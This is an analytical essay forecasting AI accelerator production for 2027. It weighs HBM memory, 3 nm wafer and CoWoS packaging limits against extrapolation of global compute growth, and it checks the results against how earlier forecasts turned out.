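Reports from the first half of 2026 mostly pointed to memory as the main constraint on AI chip output. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027 and reported that customers had offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and even the lithography machines. According to AlphaSteve's *Has HBM replaced CoWoS as the binding constraint on AI accelerator output?* (2026), Jensen Huang named memory as Nvidia's main supply problem and advanced logic as the second. techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argued that HBM had replaced packaging as the constraint.

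ksinq (2026) disagreed as early as April, arguing that 3 nm wafers were the real constraint because memory makers were adding capacity. Later reports support this view. TSMC's 3 nm output reached as many as 175,000 wafers a month in June and still fell short of demand, according to Sohail (2026), in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*. In early December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom was short of wafers, as well as optical components, circuit boards and packaging. Days later, Wei told a room of customers and toolmakers that "we have no extra wafers", as reported by Shilov (2026), in *Remember his face*.

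TSMC's Wei blamed the shortage on the companies that make chipmaking tools. TSMC has an interest in blaming them, since it decides how many machines to order and when. But its customers are also complaining about wafer supply, so there is good evidence for the shortage itself.

Packaging also remains in short supply. Chen reported in September that Amazon had won more 3 nm capacity for its chips but that CoWoS was still short. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described pressure on packaging capacity from Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia had secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of the expected total, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*.

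Given the December reports, 3 nm wafers were probably at least as scarce as memory, and probably scarcer for Broadcom. Memory had looked like the tighter limit when compared only with packaging.

Different designers can also run short of different parts, which lowers total output below the formula's level. Suppose one designer has wafers for 100,000 accelerators and memory for 60,000, and another has wafers for 60,000 and memory for 100,000. Together they have enough of both for 160,000, but they can make only 120,000 unless they trade. An industry-wide calculation therefore slightly overestimates output whenever companies hoard parts.

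### A worked forecast for 2027

The forecast below uses a standard accelerator with 288 gigabytes of HBM, as in Nvidia's B300. It counts accelerators when their parts are used, about two months before they go on sale. The low case combines all the pessimistic assumptions, and the high case combines all the optimistic ones.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers a month, average for 2027 | 175,000 | 200,000 | 219,000 |
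| AI customers' share of those wafers | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2027 | 165,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Packages per CoWoS wafer | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| HBM price per gigabyte, late 2025 | $18 | $15 | $12 |
| Gigabytes lost per memory wafer with HBM4 | 25% | 12.5% | None |

**Logic.** The low case keeps 3 nm output at its June 2026 level. The high case adds a year of growth at 25%, the rate TSMC expects for its 3 nm and 5 nm capacity. The AI shares are SemiAnalysis figures cited by ksinq, 60% for 2026 and 86% for 2027. The middle case is halfway between them.

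Some of these wafers carry chips other than accelerators. upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia Rubin computing capacity needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. With 25 sets of dies per wafer, a die yield of 75% and a packaging yield of 98%, those wafers would make about a million accelerators. A gigawatt would give each accelerator one kilowatt, including its server and cooling, which is too little. At a more realistic two kilowatts, a gigawatt runs 500,000 accelerators, so about half of the wafers must hold other chips, such as server processors and network switches. The forecast therefore halves the AI share. It then adds 3 million accelerators made on the 5 nm process, half the rate at which Nvidia was selling Blackwells in early 2026.

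In the forecast, packaging capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, which gives 1.98 million wafers in 2027 in the middle case. The low case reflects the usual error in forecasts of CoWoS capacity. The high case is optimistic, since AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 wafers a month by 2028. The four large designers can use up to 99% of the total, their highest share so far. Including outside packagers would raise the packaging limit further.

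**Memory.** Epoch estimates that the HBM market was worth $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At $15 a gigabyte, that is an annual rate of 3.0 billion gigabytes. Samsung aims to raise its HBM capacity by 47% by the end of 2026, from about 170,000 to 250,000 wafers a month, according to AlphaSteve. The forecast assumes that capacity at all three memory makers grows by 47% in 2026 and again in 2027, though the 2027 growth rate is only a guess. Average capacity in 2027 is then 1.82 times the level at the end of 2025.

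The newest memory, HBM4, needs more wafers than HBM3E for the same capacity. An HBM3E wafer yields about a third as many gigabytes as a wafer of ordinary memory, and upcurious expects this to fall towards a quarter with HBM4. That would reduce the gigabytes per wafer by up to 25%, though improvements in memory technology could offset some of the loss. The designers can get at most 97% of the supply, as they did in late 2025.

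The next table gives the number of accelerators each input would allow, in millions.

| Limit | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 14.6 | 19.1 | 23.7 |
| CoWoS packaging | 15.5 | 23.1 | 35.4 |
| HBM | 11.2 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| **Output (scarcest input)** | **11.2 (HBM)** | **15.7 (HBM)** | **22.4 (HBM)** |

HBM is the scarcest input in all three cases, but logic is nearly as scarce. In the middle case, logic wafers would run out first if accelerators averaged less than about 236 gigabytes of HBM each. Many of Google's and Amazon's chips have less memory than a B300, so the average could easily be that low. Logic would also be the limit if memory followed the middle case but 3 nm output stayed at 175,000 wafers a month and AI customers got only 60% of it.

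The forecast can be checked against current production. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October implies about 2 million accelerators, if 82% of it came from computing products at an average of $45,000 each. Amazon was making around 390,000 a quarter at the start of the year. These add up to about 12.6 million a year, excluding AMD, so the middle forecast implies growth of roughly 25%. The low case is below the current rate, so it is probably too pessimistic unless the average accelerator made today has much less memory than the standard one.

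DIGITIMES's forecast of 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027 is well above even the high case. It could still be consistent with the middle case if it counts smaller chips, since the available memory would give 26 million accelerators about 173 gigabytes each.

#### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | Range | Output, millions |
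|---|---|---|
| HBM price per gigabyte, late 2025 | $18 to $12 | 13.0 to 19.1 |
| Gigabytes lost per memory wafer | 25% to none | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Growth in HBM wafer capacity in 2027 | 25% to 70% | 14.3 to 17.1 |
| AI customers' share of 3 nm wafers | 60% to 86% | 15.7 |
| CoWoS capacity at the end of 2027 | 165,000 to 250,000 | 15.7 |

The largest error comes from misjudging the 2025 memory price, because a wrong price gives the wrong starting quantity of memory. Varying CoWoS capacity, the figure analysts report most often, across its whole range does not change the forecast. Better information about HBM output would therefore improve the forecast far more than another estimate of CoWoS capacity.

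### Shared sources and moving bottlenecks

Matching figures are weaker evidence when they share a source, as many reports of CoWoS capacity do. If n estimates are each typically wrong by e, and their errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is:

error of the average = e × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

If five estimates are each typically wrong by 20% and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by 9%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because most of the estimates are based on the same supplier's remarks, the average is typically wrong by 18%, barely better than a single estimate.

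One weakness of the 2027 forecast is that its logic limit may rest on one firm's research, even though it cites two sources. The AI share of 3 nm wafers comes from SemiAnalysis, and upcurious credits its argument to "Patel", presumably Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis. Similarly, techsoda's account of the easing packaging shortage uses TrendForce's figures, so it doesn't confirm them.

Epoch's cross-checks are better, but not fully independent. The website SemiWiki supplied both some of the capacity figures Epoch uses for CoWoS supply and market shares it uses to check its results. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* presents the component study as a check on the chip-sales estimates, although it calculates component use from those same estimates. The comparison is informative only to the extent that the outside analysts did their own counting. Nvidia's revenue, Epoch's estimate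 of Nvidia's chips and its estimate of the wafers in those chips amount to a single signal.

Forecasts can also go wrong when the bottleneck changes from one year to the next. At the end of 2024, the four designers were using 98% of CoWoS capacity, and TrendForce correctly reported that capacity would reach 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A steady rise to that level gives 645,000 wafers for the year, so a forecaster who expected the designers to keep using 98% would have predicted that they would use 632,000. Epoch estimates that they used 561,000. The forecast would have been 13% too high, even with the correct capacity figure, because packaging was no longer the scarcest input.

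The opposite mistake is to ignore an input because it used to be plentiful. Accelerators used only a tenth of advanced logic wafers in 2025, which made logic look like a minor concern a year before Wei said there were none to spare. Calculating all three limits each time avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't account for shortages of inputs outside the model, such as the circuit boards and optical parts that Broadcom lacks.

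### Extrapolating the growth of AI computing power

A much simpler method is to extrapolate the growth of total AI computing power. Epoch AI measures this in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could perform the same number of 8-bit operations per second. It counts one Google TPU v7 as about 2.3. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world total exceeded 15 million in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding the rest of the data centre.

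Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reported that total computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A summary of the same data, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At 3.3-fold annual growth, the total would rise from 15 million at the end of 2025 to 163 million by the end of 2027, with a range of 109 million to 252 million across the interval.

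Newer data suggest that this is too high. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate in 2023 at roughly sixfold, and a trend line that starts in 2022 includes that surge and extrapolates from it. In November 2026, Epoch put annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, just below the interval for the older trend. Many readers would have used that interval as a forecast for a single year, but it describes only the uncertainty about the average growth rate.

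If total computing power grew 3.3-fold in 2025, about 10.5 million of the 15 million H100 equivalents were added that year. If annual additions grow 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 26 million in 2026 and 65 million in 2027. If they follow the older trend of 3.3-fold a year, they would reach 114 million in 2027, about 1.7 times as many.

Comparing this with the bottleneck forecast requires converting the forecast's 15.7 million accelerators into computing power. Broadcom's TPUs averaged 2.5 H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the average accelerator in 2027 is 1.35 times as powerful as that, the total is 53 million H100 equivalents, about a fifth below the 2.5-fold trend. Matching that trend would take an average of 4.2 H100 equivalents per accelerator, which is possible if Rubin makes up much of the output, while matching the older trend would take 7.3.

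The case for extrapolation is that companies respond to shortages. Growth continued while the scarcest input changed from packaging to memory and then perhaps to logic, because customers paid for new production lines, TSMC moved wafers from other products to AI chips, and designers got more computing power from each chip. A model with fixed shares and yields misses most of these responses, which may explain why so many capacity forecasts have been too low. Extrapolation also relies on fewer assumptions because it needs only one data series.

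The argument for the bottleneck model is that some limits on supply can't be lifted within a year. TSMC can't make wafers in 2027 in a building it hasn't equipped, however high demand is. A trend line would not have predicted the slowdown from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power, which supports the model's main assumption that customers will buy whatever the factories can make.

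Extrapolation becomes harder to defend as spending grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so faster growth in chip production would require "dramatic economic changes".

The bottleneck model deserves more weight in forecasting the number of accelerators made in 2027, because most of the plants that will make them already exist. The trend is more useful for computing power per accelerator, which the bottleneck model doesn't predict. Capacity figures for 2029 or 2030 are mostly plans, so a trend with a wide range is probably the better starting point for those years.

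### How earlier forecasts turned out

The table compares dated forecasts from 2023 to 2025 with later estimates. They measure different things, so the errors can't be averaged.

| Forecast | Made | Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | June 2023 | HBM in AI accelerators, 2024 | At least 377 million GB | About 605 million GB | −38% |
| TSMC | April 2024 | AI revenue in 2024 | More than 2 times 2023 | More than 3 times | About −33% |
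| TSMC | January 2025 | AI revenue in 2025 | 2 times 2024 | 1.45 to 1.85 times | +8% to +38% |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Total AI computing power, end of 2025 | 18.4 million H100 equivalents | Over 15 million | Up to +23% |
| Nvidia | November 2025 | Blackwell and Rubin revenue, 2025 and 2026 | $500 billion | $525 billion | −5% |

The two forecasts made before 2025 were much too low, although their errors look worse than they were because both forecasts were minimums. Some later forecasts were too high and others too low. Nvidia's forecast was the most accurate, but when the company made it, it already had many of the orders and ten months of the two-year period had passed.

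AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* comes closest to a prediction of the world total. It projected growth of 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents when it was published to 100 million by the end of 2027, with 1.35-fold a year coming from better chips and 1.65-fold from more production. Nine months of 2.25-fold annual growth from 10 million gives the 18.4 million in the table.

That small error combines two larger ones in opposite directions. Epoch's total and its 3.3-fold trend imply only about 4.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 6 million in April 2025, so AI 2027 started from a level about 60% too high and then assumed growth that was too slow. If the 2.5-fold trend in additions continues, the total will reach about 107 million at the end of 2027, and the forecast of 100 million will look very accurate partly because these errors offset each other. Epoch's total and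 AI 2027's may also cover different chips, since Epoch leaves out several designers and anything sold before 2022.

Some well-known trends can't be used to test a forecast of AI chip output. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) tracks more than 500 machines but estimates that they represent only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If coverage rose from 10% to 20%, the measured total would double even with no new chips.

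The bottleneck model has not had a fair test yet either. Epoch's study reconstructs 2024 and 2025 from sales that had already happened, so its agreement with other estimates is weak evidence of how well the method predicts. To test it properly, someone would have to publish all three limits in advance and compare the resulting forecast with a count of accelerators made. No official count exists, although a rare disclosure by Nvidia in 2025 showed that Epoch's estimate of past Blackwell shipments was 15% too low. Epoch gives most of its individual estimates a range of about a factor of two, so when a forecast differs from one of them by 20%, the error could be in either.
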